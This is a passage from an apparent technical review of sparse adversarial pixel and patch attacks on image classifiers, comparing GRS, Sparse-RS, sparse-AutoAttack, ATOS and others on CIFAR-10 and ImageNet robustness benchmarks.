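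The results for sTRADES are hard to explain. The ranking ran in the wrong direction, the suggested colours were no better than chance, and the search accepted gradient-guided proposals less often than random ones. Yet GRS left fewer images unbroken than Sparse-RS (58.0% compared with 61.4%), a difference too large to be due to chance. The paper does not explain this. Guided proposals may be accepted less often but lower the margin more when they are, which acceptance rates would not show.

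### GRS against the other attacks

None of the images in the final comparison were used to design GRS. The table shows robust accuracy for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and one undefended ImageNet network. Most of the attacks could take up to 10,000 steps.

| Attack | Gowal, CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | ResNet-50, ImageNet, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 49.3% | 42.2% |
| PGD₀ | 23.7% | 48.2% |
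| σ-zero | 23.3% | 5.7% |
| Sparse PGD (projected) | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| Sparse-RS | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 6.3% | 2.6% |
| GRS | 4.6% | 3.3% |

GRS did better than sparse-AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 network. On the ImageNet network, sparse-AutoAttack did better by seven photos out of 1,000, which could be chance. In the 18 main tests, GRS was significantly stronger in eight, about equal in nine and weaker in one.

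GRS also needs less computation than sparse-AutoAttack. The paper counts a backward pass as two forward passes. By that count, GRS uses 30,000 forward passes on an image that it never breaks, and sparse-AutoAttack uses 70,000. In timed runs, GRS was 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast, but those runs put every image through all three parts of sparse-AutoAttack. In normal use, sparse-AutoAttack skips images that an earlier part has broken, so the speedup is smaller when the first part breaks most images.

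GreedyPixel's poor result depends on how the paper ran it. The attack had the target's own gradients, but the paper cut its ranked list to the top k pixels to keep it within the budget. With 20 pixels and eight colours for each, one pass takes 160 queries, and any later pass tries the same 20 pixels again. Wang and colleagues designed GreedyPixel to go through thousands of pixels, and with an ℓ∞ budget it nearly matched AutoAttack. The 49.3% figure is best read as a result for the top 20 pixels of a fixed gradient ranking, with all eight colours tested at each. A less restrictive version could continue down the list until it had accepted 20 changes. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the failure came from the ranking and how much from trying only 20 pixels.

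Two of the other competitors may also be stronger than they look. σ-zero tries to change as few colour values as possible, so its objective doesn't favour changing three values in one pixel over changing one value in each of three pixels, even though the comparison counts pixels. It still performed about as well as GRS on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks. PGD₀ left 48.2% of photos correctly classified on ResNet-50, while Croce and colleagues measured 18.8% with the same number of pixels. Sparse-RS had similar results in both studies, so the difference probably comes from PGD₀'s settings rather than from harder photos.

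### Patches and other groups of pixels

Gradients may be better at choosing regions than single pixels. Zhong and Liu extended sparse PGD to change whole rows of pixels or square patches by summing the gradient-based scores of the pixels in each group. They attacked the sTRADES model, which they had trained only against scattered pixels. Each row of the table gives the model's robust accuracy under the better version of sparse PGD for that row.

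| What the attack may change | Sparse-RS | Sparse PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 20 scattered pixels | 61.8% | 81.7% |
| One row | 83.1% | 54.6% |
| Two 3×3 patches | 65.5% | 46.9% |
| One 5×5 patch | 56.4% | 26.7% |

Random search did much better than the gradient attack with scattered pixels but much worse with rows and patches. The gradient's errors for single pixels may partly cancel when the attack adds them up over a patch. The network may also have learned to resist only the kind of gradient attack used in training. Or gradient steps may set the 75 colour values in a 5×5 patch much better than random search does, regardless of how well the attack chooses the patch's location. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations are right.

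Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, let an optimiser find the groups without any ranking. Their attack, ATOS, minimises a classification loss plus a penalty that approximates the number of changed groups:

Σ (1 − exp(−‖δ_G‖₂² / 2σ²)), summed over the groups G

A group can be one colour value, one pixel or a square window that overlaps its neighbours. The penalty for a group is zero if nothing in it changes, and close to 1 if the change is much larger than σ. ATOS starts with a large σ, which makes the problem easier to optimise, and reduces it in stages until the total penalty is close to the number of changed groups. Overlapping windows favour clustered changes, because neighbouring changes share windows. An optional second penalty limits the largest single change.

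Against a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, untargeted ATOS changed 98 pixels, compared with 393 for PGD₀ and 503 for an earlier attack called GSA-SCAD. Against a vision transformer, however, untargeted ATOS changed 211 pixels, more than PGD₀ (170) or GSA-SCAD (142). This contradicts Heshmati and colleagues' statement that ATOS needed the fewest pixels in every case except a targeted attack on the ResNet-152. They didn't compare ATOS with sparse PGD, Sparse-RS or σ-zero, so it is unclear how it ranks among current pixel attacks.

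Heshmati and colleagues also measured how much each attack's changes overlapped with JSMA's saliency map. Their "interpretability score" is the Euclidean length of the part of the perturbation where the map exceeds a threshold, divided by the length of the whole perturbation. ATOS's window version scored higher than an earlier group attack, StrAttack, and about the same as another, Homotopy. They take this as a sign that ATOS changes the places that matter most to the network. But the perturbation and the saliency map are both derived from gradients, so an attack could score highly by changing pixels with steep gradients, even if changing others would have lowered the margin more.

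### Other attributions as the ranking

GRS and the measurements behind it use only gradients, so they don't show whether integrated gradients, SHAP or layer-wise relevance propagation would rank pixels better or worse. Hsieh and colleagues and Trędowicz and colleagues compared several attributions within one attack, but kept each ranking fixed and allowed changes to at least 5% of the image.

Integrated gradients account for curvature by averaging the gradient along a path, but the standard method moves every pixel towards the baseline at once, so the average also reflects what happens as the rest of the image fades to black. If only one pixel moves, from its old value to its new one, the average gradient multiplied by the change equals the exact effect of changing that pixel. However, changing the pixel and running the classifier gives the same answer in one query. CornerSearch already does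 this on the clean image, and it still did worse than random search.

GRS would be convenient for testing other rankings, because an experimenter could replace only the score for adding pixels with any attribution and use random choice as the control. A slow attribution need not slow the attack much, since the ranking changes only after a successful swap. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the paper's estimates imply that about 2% of single swaps succeed late in the search. At that rate, an attribution that takes 50 gradient calls would add an average of about one call per step. Final robust accuracy would be a poor measure for comparing rankings, since GRS already succeeds on all but a few per cent of images for many networks. The number of steps to success, or the result with only five or ten pixels, would make a better ranking's advantage easier to detect.
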